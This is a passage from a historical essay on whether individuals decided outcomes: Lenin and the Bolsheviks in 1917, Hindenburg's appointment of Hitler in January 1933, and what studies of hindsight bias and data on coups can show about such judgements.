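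Plekhanov could accept this if no substitute was available in October. His argument works for France in 1799 because several ambitious generals wanted the same thing, had the reputation to get it and were available. Whether it works for Russia depends on who else wanted what Lenin wanted and whether anyone would have followed them.

### April: turning the party against the government

In mid-March Lev Kamenev and Joseph Stalin came back from exile in Siberia and took over *Pravda*, the party's newspaper in Petrograd. They offered the Provisional Government conditional support, and the party began discussing a reunion with the Mensheviks. Lenin arrived from Switzerland on the night of 3 April. In what became known as the April Theses, he opposed the war and any support for the government, and called for the transfer of all power to the soviets.

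Lenin's proposals startled his party. Catherine Merridale's *Lenin on the Train* (2016) reports that its Petersburg Committee rejected them by thirteen votes to two. Kamenev told readers of *Pravda* that they were Lenin's personal opinion. Yet by the end of April Lenin had won. According to Trotsky's *The History of the Russian Revolution*, 149 delegates met for a party conference on 24 April, and the opposition never got more than seven votes on the main disputed questions. Lenin did lose on whether to attend an international socialist conference in Stockholm, which he alone voted against.

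Other Bolsheviks shared Lenin's view of the Provisional Government. Bolshevik workers in the Vyborg district of Petrograd already thought that the class which had won the revolution should take power, and they had threatened to expel Kamenev and Stalin from the party. A small group of Central Committee members in the city had also rejected the government in early March, before the returning exiles pushed them aside. These people agreed with much of what Lenin wanted, but they had already lost the argument once. Trotsky thought the workers lacked only the theory to defend their position, though a recognised leader would have helped them at least as much.

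Leon Trotsky himself was the other candidate. He had argued since 1906 that Russian workers, once in power, could not stop at a democratic republic. But he was not yet a Bolshevik, and he reached Petrograd a month after Lenin. Trotsky (1924) recalled in *Lenin Before October* that he told Lenin in early May that nothing separated him from the April Theses. He shared Lenin's view but lacked the means to impose it on the Bolsheviks, who had 15,000 members in the city. The independent group he was associated with had about 1,000 workers there.

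Lenin's quick victory may show his exceptional authority, or it may show that most of the party was ready to follow him. The membership had more than tripled since February, and many of the recruits were impatient young workers and soldiers. Trotsky wrote during his long struggle with Stalin and had good reason to dwell on Stalin's mistakes, but even he says that Lenin's arrival only hastened a conflict that was bound to come.

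The historian Lars Lih goes further, arguing that the older Bolshevik programme already pointed towards overthrowing a liberal government, according to Corr's *Lenin's April Theses and the Russian Revolution*. On this view, Lenin's quarrel with Kamenev was largely a misunderstanding, Lenin later retreated from some of what he had said, and the party won support that autumn with a message closer to his opponents' message. Weekly Worker's *a hundred years is enough* likewise treats the story of Lenin defeating Kamenev as part of a cult. If Lih is right, someone else could easily have done what Lenin did in April, because the party hardly needed to change course.

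Corr's main objection is that Lih reads 1917 back into 1905. In 1905 the Bolsheviks planned to join a provisional government and push it leftwards from inside, so they had no policy of overthrowing one. On the eve of the Tsar's fall they were still hailing a future "Provisional Revolutionary Government" in their leaflets. By the end of March, Kamenev and Stalin had done nothing to remove the existing government. This last point is the most damaging, but it does not show that they would never have tried. *Pravda* had suggested in late March that the soviets would have to take over at some stage, so part of the disagreement was about timing.

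Timing mattered a great deal in 1917, though perhaps less in April than later. The Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries joined the government in May and had lost many supporters because of it by the autumn. A Bolshevik party under Kamenev would have seen this, and its own members would have pressed it to break with the government. It would probably have done so by the summer, though with less discipline and perhaps after a split.

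### The train through Germany

Lenin's journey back to Russia is the best-known accident of the revolution. Britain and France would not let anti-war exiles cross their territory, so he travelled through Germany, whose government hoped he would help take Russia out of the war. Novack, in *From Lenin To Castro*, calls it a lucky chance that the German General Staff let him through.

Germany's permission was less of a fluke than it looks. Germany had a lasting reason to send home Russians who opposed the war, and the idea of an exchange came from Yuly Martov, a leader of the Menshevik left. Martov and others waited for approval from Petrograd, then gave up and went home through Germany as well, arriving on 9 May, about five weeks after Lenin. Trotsky, too, was only delayed. The British took him off a ship in Canada and held him in a camp for about a month.

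If the Germans had refused Lenin passage by train in March, or he had insisted on waiting with the other exiles, he would most likely still have reached Petrograd by mid-May. He would have missed the April conference and the first crisis over the government's war aims. At worst he would have found the party divided, or halfway to a merger with the Mensheviks, whom some delegates still wanted as allies at the end of April. Dealing with this would have taken time, but he would still have had five months before October.

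Lenin's survival was much less certain. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes how he nearly fell through the ice in December 1907 while escaping from Finland with drunken guides. In July 1917, after armed demonstrations in Petrograd had failed, the government ordered his arrest, and he told Trotsky that their enemies would now shoot them. Trotsky thought army officers would have killed Lenin if they had caught him in the first days. Lenin hid until October. On the night he came out, according to the man with him, a government patrol stopped him, took him for a harmless drunk and let him go. No lasting interest of a foreign government protected him on any of these occasions.

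### October: insurrection or delay

By the autumn the Provisional Government's offensive had collapsed, peasants were seizing land without waiting for the promised law, and food was short in the cities. At the end of August General Kornilov, the army's commander, sent troops towards Petrograd, and the socialist parties armed workers to stop him. The Bolsheviks gained most from this. They won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, and their vote share in Moscow's municipal elections rose from about 11 per cent in June to about 51 per cent in September.

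From his hiding place in September, Lenin wrote to the Central Committee demanding an immediate insurrection. Its members were so alarmed that they voted on whether to keep only one copy of his letters. At the end of the month he offered to resign. On 10 October he attended a committee meeting in disguise, and the twelve members present voted ten to two for insurrection in principle. Kamenev voted against, as did Grigory Zinoviev, who had travelled home on the train with Lenin.

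Kamenev and Zinoviev thought the party could win a third or more of the seats in the Constituent Assembly and, with the soviets behind it, force its programme through. They argued that an uprising risked losing everything, since most of the country did not yet support the party. Enough Bolsheviks shared some of these doubts that six people at a larger meeting on 16 October backed a motion to wait for the party's delegates to the coming Congress of Soviets.

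Other leaders were more willing to act. Trotsky had far more power to do so than in May, since he now belonged to the party, chaired the Petrograd Soviet, and had influence over the Military Revolutionary Committee, the Soviet body that much of the garrison looked to for orders. But he wanted the seizure to coincide with the Congress of Soviets and to look like a defence of it, while Lenin thought it criminal to wait. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch argues in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976) that the party was right to resist Lenin. Many soldiers and workers would fight for the soviets but not at the call of a single party, he argues, so the rising Lenin had wanted in September would probably have failed.

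The government's own action determined when the seizure began. Before dawn on 24 October, Alexander Kerensky, the prime minister, sent cadets to close two Bolshevik newspapers. The Military Revolutionary Committee treated this as an attack on the Soviet and began taking over bridges, stations and the telephone exchange. The historian Rex Wade regards Kerensky's move as a stroke of luck for Lenin, who had failed to persuade his own party to act before the congress opened. When Lenin reached the party's headquarters that night, he pressed for a full overthrow, and the Bolsheviks arrested the ministers in the early hours of 26 October.

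Others could organise the rising, and did so better than Lenin would have, but it is harder to name anyone else who could have persuaded the Central Committee to accept one. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that the October Revolution "was the work of one man", meaning it would not have happened without him, since the other leaders lacked either the will for it or a following in the party. That may be too strong, because a party that had the garrison's loyalty might have reacted to Kerensky's raid even without a prior vote. But a Central Committee that had not been arguing about insurrection for six weeks would have been more likely to do no more than reopen the newspapers.

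### Trotsky against his own theory

Trotsky came to think that Lenin was indispensable. Socialist Worker's *Can individuals change history?* quotes his 1935 diary, in which he wrote that October would have happened without him if Lenin had been there, but not if both had been absent. He doubted that he could have overcome the other leaders' resistance alone. He is more careful in his *History*, where he says that nobody can confidently claim the party would have found its way without Lenin, and that it might have missed its opportunity "for years".

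Isaac Deutscher, Trotsky's biographer and an admirer, thought that Trotsky's claim that the revolution depended on Lenin contradicted Marxism. If lasting economic and social forces make revolutions, he reasoned, one that decided the fate of a century could not depend on one man's presence. Following Plekhanov, he argued that Trotsky himself or a team of Bolshevik leaders might have taken Lenin's place, and that communists had since taken power in China and Yugoslavia under leaders he considered lesser. He suspected that Trotsky exaggerated Lenin's importance out of a psychological need for a counterweight to Stalin. In 1964 Hook also held that Trotsky had departed from Marxism, but praised him for abandoning its dogma.

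The American Trotskyist George Novack tried to defend both Trotsky and the theory by arguing that historical forces prevail in the long run, given enough chances, but may be nearly balanced in any particular crisis. A leader may then decide the outcome. Lenin's authority also had objective causes. He had spent two decades building the party, and nobody else, Trotsky included, had comparable standing among its members. Novack added that workers' movements elsewhere in Europe and in Asia were defeated in the 1920s and 1930s because they lacked such leadership.

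This answers the charge of contradiction, but the theory then explains little about 1917. If the long run has no limit, a revolution that has not happened could always still happen. Novack's argument requires opportunities to recur, while Trotsky's remark was that this one could be lost for years. Lenin clearly believed the opportunity would soon pass. He feared that the government would surrender Petrograd to the Germans, and elections to the Constituent Assembly were due in November, after which seizing power would mean defying a parliament the whole country had just elected.

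The comparisons with other countries do not settle whether anyone could have replaced Lenin. Defeats elsewhere differed from Russia in much more than leadership, since few of those states had an army disintegrating in the middle of a war. The successes Deutscher cites came after 1917 and partly because of it, so they are poor evidence that an earlier revolution would have found its own leader. Novack's point about standing within the party seems the most useful part of the exchange, because it explains why a capable substitute could be available and still be unable to take over. Plekhanov's generals did not face this difficulty, because a country looking for a soldier to restore order will accept one from outside the faction in power.

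### The government's fall, a coalition and one-party rule

The broadest outcome, the end of the Provisional Government, depended least on Lenin. Rabinowitch gives a preliminary count of 670 delegates to the Congress of Soviets, which opened on 25 October. About 300 were Bolsheviks, but 505 had come committed to transferring all power to the soviets. Even if the Bolsheviks had waited for the congress, it would very probably have declared the government at an end. Few troops were willing to defend the government.

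Sean McMeekin would object that Lenin had helped to create this situation. In a chapter of Brenton's collection *Historically Inevitable* (2016), he stresses that Germany gave the Bolsheviks money as well as a train. By early summer they were printing more than 100,000 copies of their newspapers for soldiers, at a time when discipline in the army had partly recovered. Nobody can measure the papers' effect, but the Soviet had issued its order undermining officers' authority a month before Lenin arrived, and the failed June offensive gave soldiers their own reasons to stop fighting. Without Lenin the government might have lasted somewhat longer, but it had no plan for ending the war that was destroying it.

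The most likely alternative to what happened was a coalition of all the socialist parties. On its first night the congress unanimously approved Martov's proposal for talks on forming one. Then most of the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries walked out to protest the seizure of power already under way, and the talks lost their purpose. Lenin's insistence on acting before the congress probably mattered most here, although he had needed Kerensky's raid to get his way. A few days later the railway workers' union threatened to strike unless the parties shared power, and Kamenev negotiated for the Bolsheviks. Lenin and Trotsky opposed a real compromise. When they prevailed, Kamenev, Zinoviev and three others resigned from the Central Committee.

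One-party rule depended much more on Lenin. Without him, the Bolsheviks would probably have followed Kamenev's policy of coalition in November, since its main opponent in the party would have been Trotsky, a newcomer. Even then, the coalition might not have lasted. Some of the Bolsheviks' rivals demanded that Lenin and Trotsky stay out of any government, the parties disagreed about the war, and the Socialist Revolutionaries went on to win the most votes for the Constituent Assembly. Lenin's government shut down the assembly after one sitting in January 1918. A coalition led by Kamenev would have had to either accept the assembly's majority or dismiss it, and his record in October suggests he would have looked for a deal.

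## Germany: how much turned on Hindenburg's choice in January 1933

Adolf Hitler had better reason in January 1933 than Lenin had in October 1917 to fear that his opportunity would soon pass, because his Nazi Party was losing votes, members and money. Yet on 30 January President Paul von Hindenburg made him chancellor, the head of the German government, after turning him down twice in the previous six months. How much Hindenburg's decision mattered depends on whether a third refusal would have ended Hitler's chances or only delayed him.

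### Government by decree

Germany had been a parliamentary democracy, known as the Weimar Republic, since 1919. Its constitution also gave an elected president large powers, and Borowsky (2005) explains in *Zerstörung oder Zusammenbruch?* ("Destruction or Collapse?") how three of these powers worked together. The president could appoint the chancellor, dissolve the national parliament (the Reichstag) and issue emergency decrees with the force of law. The Reichstag could repeal a decree by majority vote, but the president could respond by dissolving it.

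Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag in July 1930. The last government with a parliamentary majority had broken up in March in a dispute over unemployment insurance, as the Depression was putting millions out of work. The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party, had no majority. When the Reichstag rejected part of his financial programme by 256 votes to 193, he issued the whole programme by decree. Two days later the Reichstag repealed the decree by 236 to 221. Brüning announced the dissolution and then reissued the decree in a harsher form, although most legal scholars thought a government could not decree a bill that the Reichstag had rejected. The Nazis had expected to win 40 to 50 seats in the election that followed, but they won 107.

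| Reichstag election | Nazi share of the vote | Nazi seats |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 |
| July 1932 | 37.4% | 230 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 |

Brüning stayed in office until May 1932 because the Social Democrats, the main party loyal to the Republic, feared something worse and would not vote him out. General Kurt von Schleicher, who handled the army's political affairs and had Hindenburg's confidence, then persuaded the president to drop him. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, Schleicher wanted to use Hitler's popularity to rewrite the constitution on authoritarian lines, because conservatives had too few voters to do it alone. Hindenburg replaced Brüning with Schleicher's candidate, Franz von Papen, an aristocrat with little political experience.

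In July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to destroy the Republic, together won more than half the vote. They could bring down any government that depended on the Reichstag but would never form one together, so whoever governed needed Hindenburg's decrees. Hitler needed Hindenburg too, because he had insisted on gaining office legally ever since police and soldiers quickly put down his armed revolt in Munich in 1923.

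### Two refusals and an appointment

Hitler met Hindenburg on 13 August 1932 and demanded complete control of the government. *Otto Meissner's Minutes of the Second Meeting between Hitler and Hindenburg*, written by the president's state secretary, records Hindenburg's answer as "a clear, unyielding No". Hindenburg said he could not justify to God, his conscience or the fatherland giving all authority to one party, especially one so hostile to people who disagreed with it. He instead offered Hitler a share in Papen's government, but Hitler refused.

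After the Nazis lost two million votes in November, Papen resigned, and Hindenburg said Hitler could be chancellor if he found a majority in the Reichstag. Hitler wanted to rule by presidential decree instead. The news agency JTA reported in *President Von Hindenburg Refuses to Give Adolph Hitler Chancellorship* that the president refused because he feared Hitler would use the emergency powers to set up a party dictatorship. Hitler did so within months of taking office.

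Schleicher became chancellor in early December and hoped to bring some Nazis into government through Gregor Strasser, the party's chief organiser, who favoured joining a coalition. Hitler forbade it, and Strasser resigned his party posts without taking a faction with him. Papen wanted revenge on Schleicher for replacing him as chancellor. He met Hitler secretly at a banker's house in Cologne on 4 January and again six days later in Berlin. At first Papen wanted to be chancellor, with Hitler as his deputy. In mid-January the Nazis won back half their November losses in an election in the small state of Lippe. Hitler still insisted on the chancellorship, but for the first time he considered a cabinet in which conservatives held many of the important posts.

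The Reichstag was due to meet on 31 January and would have voted Schleicher out. Schleicher asked Hindenburg to dissolve it and postpone new elections beyond the constitutional limit of sixty days. When Papen had wanted much the same weeks earlier, Schleicher had warned that it would mean fighting the Nazis and the Communists at once, and that the army could not win. Hindenburg refused Schleicher's request on the same grounds, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January.

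In testimony from November 1945 (*Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President*), Meissner said that Hindenburg hesitated until the end of January and would have preferred Papen as chancellor. Papen won him over by arguing that conservative ministers would restrain Hitler, and that a Nazi revolt was likely if this opportunity was missed too. The president's son Oskar, who had opposed the Nazis, spent an hour alone with Hitler. In the taxi home he said only that it could not be helped and the Nazis would have to be taken into the government.

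Meissner went on to serve Hitler, so he had good reason to say that the turning point came in a room he had not entered. According to the New York Review essay, both he and Oskar were moving towards Hitler earlier in the month. But Meissner's account of a reluctant Hindenburg fits the two previous refusals. The cabinet that the president finally accepted had only two Nazis besides Hitler. Papen was vice-chancellor, and Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the right-wing Nationalists, was in charge of the economy.

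### Turner's case that Hitler could have been stopped

The American historian Henry Ashby Turner wrote a book about January 1933, *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996). It opens with the newspapers of New Year's Day, when many journalists thought the danger from Hitler was over. The Social Democrats' paper ran an editorial titled "Rise and Fall of Hitler". A writer in the *Berliner Tageblatt* imagined telling his grandchildren about a man the whole world used to discuss, called something like Adalbert Hitler.

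Turner thought the Republic was probably doomed, but he did not think its fall had to bring Hitler to power. David Frum's review in the Washington Examiner, *Hitler Could Have Been Stopped*, sets out the argument. Schleicher was minister of defence as well as chancellor, most officers would obey orders, big business distrusted the Nazis, and the trade unions liked his plans for public works. Turner concluded that "no insuperable obstacles" prevented an able and ambitious general from establishing military rule. He thought such a regime would have been "authoritarian, but not totalitarian; nationalistic, but not racist". It might have fought Poland over lost territory, but it would not have attempted genocide or declared war on the industrialised world. Turner expected it to end when the generals quarrelled and Germany's republicans regained control.

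Ian Kershaw, in the first volume of his biography of Hitler, *Hubris* (1998), also writes that "there was no inevitability about Hitler's accession to power". In his account, a smaller change would have prevented it. Hindenburg would have had to grant Schleicher the dissolution of the Reichstag he had readily granted Papen, with a longer delay before elections. Kershaw notes that at eleven o'clock on 30 January the new ministers were still arguing outside the president's door, and the appointment might have fallen through. Like Turner, he thought Hitler's appointment was avoidable but expected authoritarian government to follow in any case.

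### Whether the window was closing

Their argument holds only if the Nazi decline was real and lasting. Turner cites internal Nazi warnings that the party had reached the limit of its support and would probably lose more votes at the next election. It had fought three national campaigns in a year and was deep in debt, and some units of the SA, its paramilitary wing, had broken away. The party had lost votes for several reasons besides the economy, including Nazi violence and attacks on Hindenburg, so the decline might have continued even if the economy recovered slowly.

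The result in Lippe is weak evidence against this, because the party could concentrate its speakers and money on such a small state. A better objection is that the Nazis still had a third of the national vote and the largest group in the Reichstag. Strasser's failure also showed that Hitler could hold the party together in bad times. The Nazis could have lost several more points and still been the only mass movement conservatives were willing to work with.

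The effect of economic recovery is harder to judge. The historian Dan Diner, whom Hitz and Braun quote in *1933*, says the Nazis were declining as the economy improved, and Turner and Kershaw also see the economy turning. But registered unemployment stood at about six million in January 1933, almost the same as a year earlier, so families without work had seen little of the improvement. Most historians now think the worst was over, but voters could hardly have known that, and recovery might have taken a year or more to shrink the Nazi vote much further.

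Hitler also had another chance ahead. Hindenburg was eighty-five and died in August 1934. Unless somebody had suspended elections by then, his death would have forced a new presidential election, and Hitler had come second in the last one with over a third of the vote. Timothy Ryback's *Takeover* (2024) follows three rounds of bargaining over Hitler's entry into government, in August, November and January, of which the first two failed. All three arose from the lack of a parliamentary majority and the conservatives' need for popular support. Such opportunities would have kept coming while the Nazi Party held together, although each might have offered Hitler less than the one before. His chances were therefore probably declining, but more slowly than the New Year newspapers supposed.

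The belief that the Nazis' chance of taking power was closing influenced both sides of the bargain in Germany, whether or not it was correct, as similar beliefs had influenced events in Rome and Petrograd. Peter Fritzsche, whose *Hitler's First Hundred Days* the New York Review essay also discusses, argues that the conservatives could not risk letting Hitler ruin his party, because they would then have had no popular support against the left. Hitler now asked for less than total power. The Nazi decline that reassured republicans therefore made a deal easier to reach. Republican newspapers were broadly right about the party's votes and debts, but Hitler's appointment still surprised them because it depended on private conversations among about a dozen people.

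### Whether Schleicher would have governed

Turner's alternative is more doubtful than his claim that Hitler was avoidable. According to Jones's research, which Beck and Jones summarise in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, Schleicher spent a year trying to tame the Nazis by giving them a share of responsibility, though never the chancellorship. He switched to suppressing them only after that failed, and by then few people trusted him. At the end he recommended Hitler as his successor, either from spite towards Papen, as Frum tells it, or to keep Papen out.

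A coup without Hindenburg would also have meant asking officers to disobey their commander-in-chief, the most revered soldier in the country. Schleicher's hold on the army was weaker than it looked. General Werner von Blomberg agreed to replace him as minister of defence and supported a cabinet under Hitler. Turner blames Schleicher for lacking the will to act, but Hindenburg's authority was also an obstacle.

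Kershaw's version avoids most of these difficulties, since Hindenburg had only to say yes. It also follows the rule that counterfactuals should rest on options people seriously considered. But it leaves open what would have happened next. Schleicher's warning about civil war may have been right, since the SA had some 400,000 men and the peace treaty limited the army to 100,000. However, Hitler had avoided fighting the state since 1923, and many SA men wanted jobs more than they wanted to die for the cause. A few months of emergency rule, with the Nazis angry but mostly passive, seems at least as likely as a civil war.

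### Whether democracy was already lost

Some historians think Germany's longer history matters more than the events of these few weeks. Beck and Jones describe three versions of the claim that Germany took a special path, or *Sonderweg*. George Mosse traced it to a long tradition of racial and anti-liberal thought, which he considered so strong that Hitler or someone like him would probably have come to power even without the Depression. Fritz Fischer found the same alliance of elites before 1914 and in the last years of Weimar. Hans-Ulrich Wehler pointed to the weakness of the liberal middle class and the survival of a pre-industrial upper class.

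Mosse's version is the hardest to reconcile with the election figures. In 1928, before the Depression, the Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote. Mosse's defenders can answer that hostility to democracy extended well beyond the Nazis, since Hugenberg's Nationalists took 73 seats in that election. That would help explain a right-wing government of some kind, but not why Hitler led it. These accounts rely on conditions that lasted for decades, which cannot explain why the Nazis went from 12 seats to 230 in four years.

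The constitution made presidential rule possible, but Hindenburg decided who would benefit from it. Borowsky notes that he denied the use of emergency decrees to Hermann Müller, the Social Democrat who led the last majority government, and promised them to Brüning immediately afterwards. Historians disagree about how far the constitution itself was to blame. Ullrich, in his recent history of the Republic's collapse, counts the president's powers among the causes, while Thomas Weber, in Weber, Ullrich and colleagues' *Deutschland 1933* (2023), rejects the idea that the seeds of self-destruction were sown in 1919.

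The strongest structural argument concerns the elites around Hindenburg. Borowsky contrasts Karl Dietrich Erdmann, who thought parliamentary government destroyed itself when its parties stopped compromising, with Eberhard Kolb, who thought the right dismantled it deliberately. Good evidence supports Kolb. In December 1929, three months before Müller's government fell, Schleicher and Meissner told Brüning that Hindenburg would not keep it. By January 1930 the president's circle was describing the planned replacement as "anti-parliamentary". The parties' quarrel gave the circle an occasion to replace the government, and the Social Democrats made this easier by refusing a compromise over unemployment insurance.

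On Kolb's account, the end of parliamentary rule looks inevitable from the standpoint of 1933, but a small group had brought it about three years earlier. The decisions that mattered most for democracy came at a different time from those that mattered most for Hitler. By the November 1932 election, democrats had little room left. The Nazis lost ground, but the Communists and the Nationalists both gained, and the three parties together won nearly 59 per cent of the vote.

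Volker Ullrich's *Fateful Hours* (English edition, 2025) argues that no direct path led from 1930 to 30 January 1933 and that the crisis could have ended in various ways. Andrew Bernard objects in the Washington Examiner's *False echoes of Weimar* (2025) that by then most of the ways to stop Hitler were no longer democratic. Another reviewer, in an extract on Book Marks' *Fateful Hours* page, complains that Ullrich never shows how democracy might have recovered under his alternatives. Both objections are fair. Turner's alternative of rule by the generals and Kershaw's of postponed elections would both have stopped Hitler by suspending the constitution. At best, they would have made a later return to democracy easier than it was after 1945.

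Karl Dietrich Bracher reconciled structural and accidental explanations in a way that still seems right. He held that a deadlock between economic interests had paralysed the state, and that this paralysis gave a few individuals far more influence than usual. If the Reichstag had had a working majority, Papen's private advice to Hindenburg would have mattered little. Lindenfeld (1999) reached a similar position in *Causality, Chaos Theory, and the End of the Weimar Republic*, a commentary on Turner, arguing that crises depend sensitively on local conditions.

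### The industrial accident

Germans use the word *Betriebsunfall*, an industrial accident, for the view opposite to the special path, that Hitler's rise was a mishap in an otherwise sound country. Fischer fought this idea and titled a 1992 collection of essays, in German, "Hitler was no industrial accident". The idea's appeal has little to do with evidence, because it lets a nation regard the dictatorship as something that happened to it.

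Turner also emphasises luck, but for the opposite purpose. He argues that because Hindenburg, Papen and Schleicher could have chosen differently, they are to blame for what they chose. Hans Mommsen worried that blaming a few men, above all Hitler, would excuse everyone else, including the voters and officials who went along. The two arguments are compatible. Few Germans decided who became chancellor, but Hitler would have been of no use to Papen without the more than thirteen million people who had voted for his party the previous summer.

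The comparison with a workplace accident is apt in a way its users did not intend, because injuries are likely in a factory with unguarded machines, whoever suffers them. Germany in 1932 was ruled by decree, its parliament could not form a government, and the president's friends were looking for a popular partner to help them abolish parliament. Some kind of authoritarian takeover was likely, and many people expected one. A takeover by Hitler, in January 1933 and on the terms he got, was much less likely. Ryback's reconstruction from contemporary newspapers shows how little observers expected it, though this is evidence that it was hard to foresee and only indirectly that it depended on chance.

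### From chancellor to dictator

Hitler's appointment did not by itself make him a dictator. Beck and Jones treat the seizure of power as a process running from Papen's appointment in June 1932 to the purge of June 1934, and follow Bracher in dividing the Nazi part into four stages. In the first, which lasted until the end of February 1933, Hitler was still testing how far he could go. He had Hindenburg call elections for 5 March and restrict free speech, the press and assembly. Papen had put himself in charge of Prussia, which contained about three-fifths of Germany's people, but Hermann Göring, one of the two other Nazis in the cabinet, controlled its police. On 22 February some 50,000 men from the SA and other right-wing forces became auxiliary police there.

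On the night of 27 February somebody set fire to the Reichstag. The police caught a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, and historians still dispute whether he acted alone. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that let the government imprison people without trial and take over the state governments. The fire was a trigger in the sense used for 1914. Hitler would probably have found another pretext, since the restrictions and the auxiliary police came before the fire, but perhaps not one as frightening or as soon.

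Even with the police, the radio and the decrees on Hitler's side and many opponents in prison, the Nazis won only 44 per cent on 5 March and needed the Nationalists' 8 per cent for a majority. That result suggests how much he depended on the chancellorship. Later that month the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament. The Act needed a two-thirds majority, and Ludwig Kaas, chairman of the Centre Party, persuaded most of the party's deputies to vote for it, partly out of fear of Nazi violence. By the summer the Nazis were the only party left.

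Others could have stopped Hitler at several points after his appointment. Hindenburg could dismiss a chancellor whenever he liked, the army could have backed him, and the conservative ministers outnumbered the Nazis in the cabinet. Their failure to act was no accident, because they shared Hitler's wish to exclude the left, welcomed much of what he did to it, and had no intention of defending the people he attacked first. According to *The ego chosen by fate* in Times Higher Education, Kershaw adds that Hitler had to do relatively little himself, because officials did what they supposed he would want. The appointment therefore made dictatorship very likely but not certain, and it became harder to undo each month.

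Hitler did not regard the matter as settled either. On 17 June 1934 Papen gave a speech at Marburg attacking the regime's radicals, while the army was alarmed by the SA's ambitions. Thirteen days later Hitler had the SA's leaders killed, along with several conservatives and Schleicher and his wife. Papen survived under house arrest. Hindenburg, who alone could still have dismissed Hitler, sent him a telegram of thanks. He died a month later, and Hitler took over his office.

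## What forecasts and large samples of coups can and cannot foresee

Everyone who reads about Rome in 49 BC, Petrograd in 1917 or Berlin in January 1933 already knows who won. Psychologists have measured how much this knowledge distorts judgements of what people could have foreseen at the time. Political scientists instead collect hundreds of coups and check whether a formula using only earlier information could have picked out the countries where they happened.

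### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

The classic experiment on hindsight is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage on that war gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group read only the passage, and four other groups read it with an extra sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of the four got a different ending, so three of the endings were false. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

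| Ending | Average estimate by students told nothing | Average estimate by students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which gave him 24 comparisons like those in the table. In all 24, students rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending they believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed the British had won thought it important that the officers had learned caution, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought this much less important. Hardly anyone called the reported ending certain.

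The students were not obviously wrong, because an outcome is evidence. Fischhoff grants that a judge who had seen four identical wars, two of them Gurkha victories, would be right to raise the odds after hearing of a third victory. The students in his second experiment are harder to excuse. He told them the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, and they overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

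Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so it is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to justify subtracting 10.8 points from a historian's estimate. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it.

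Experts can also err in the opposite direction. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how specialists in world politics judge what might have happened. Those who liked tidy general theories tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way, especially when the claim threatened a theory they held. But Tetlock and Lebow could also lead experts to see too many near misses. They asked how likely a peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had been at successive points in the crisis, and how likely a more violent ending had been. The two estimates should add up to 100 per cent, and they came fairly close when the experts judged all the violent endings together. When the experts judged the violent endings separately, for instance according to whether the fighting would have stayed in the Caribbean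 and whether anyone would have used nuclear weapons, those estimates added up to much more than the single estimate had, and the total went well over 100 per cent.

Suppose a historian thinks peace had an 80 per cent chance and violence 20. If he is then asked about six kinds of violence one at a time, he may give each of them 8 per cent, because each seems possible once he has pictured it. The chances he has given now add up to 128 per cent. The experts least attached to general theories were the most likely to make this mistake.

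Turner's account of January 1933 goes through the month almost day by day and describes one chance after another to stop Hitler, so a reader may overestimate how many good chances there were. A book on the long history of German hostility to liberalism has the opposite effect, because its author has selected the facts that fit the ending. It helps to list every possible ending, including the real one, and adjust their estimated probabilities until they add up to 100 percent. The estimates will then be consistent with each other, though they may still be wrong.

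### What counts as a coup

Researchers can check estimates about several hundred events, but not an estimate about a single one. Several of the forecasts described below rely on the list in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled from fourteen earlier lists. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

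By this definition there were 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them succeeded. Attempts were most common in the mid-1960s and have declined since, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Africa had 169, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. The success rate peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, then fell until about 2000, but 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. A newer version of the list runs to September 2023 and contains 491 attempts, of which 49.8 per cent succeeded.

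An average success rate of one half would result if every coup were a coin toss once it had begun, but also if half the plotters were certain to win and the other half certain to lose. An outsider who knows only the first reports of tanks in the streets can use the average to estimate the plotters' chances, but it is little help in judging how close any particular coup was.

Only Caesar's march clearly fits Powell and Thyne's definition. Hindenburg appointed Hitler legally, and their list excludes rulers who, like Hitler, take office legally and then seize extra powers. The Bolsheviks acted through the Petrograd Soviet, which was as much a rival to the state as a part of it. So these data are mainly evidence about soldiers and ministers who turn on their own government. They also omit every opportunity for a coup that nobody took, and probably some attempts in countries with few foreign reporters.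 Powell and Thyne could find no evidence for 171 of the attempts on earlier lists, although these gaps did not vary significantly by region or decade.

### Lasting risk and triggers

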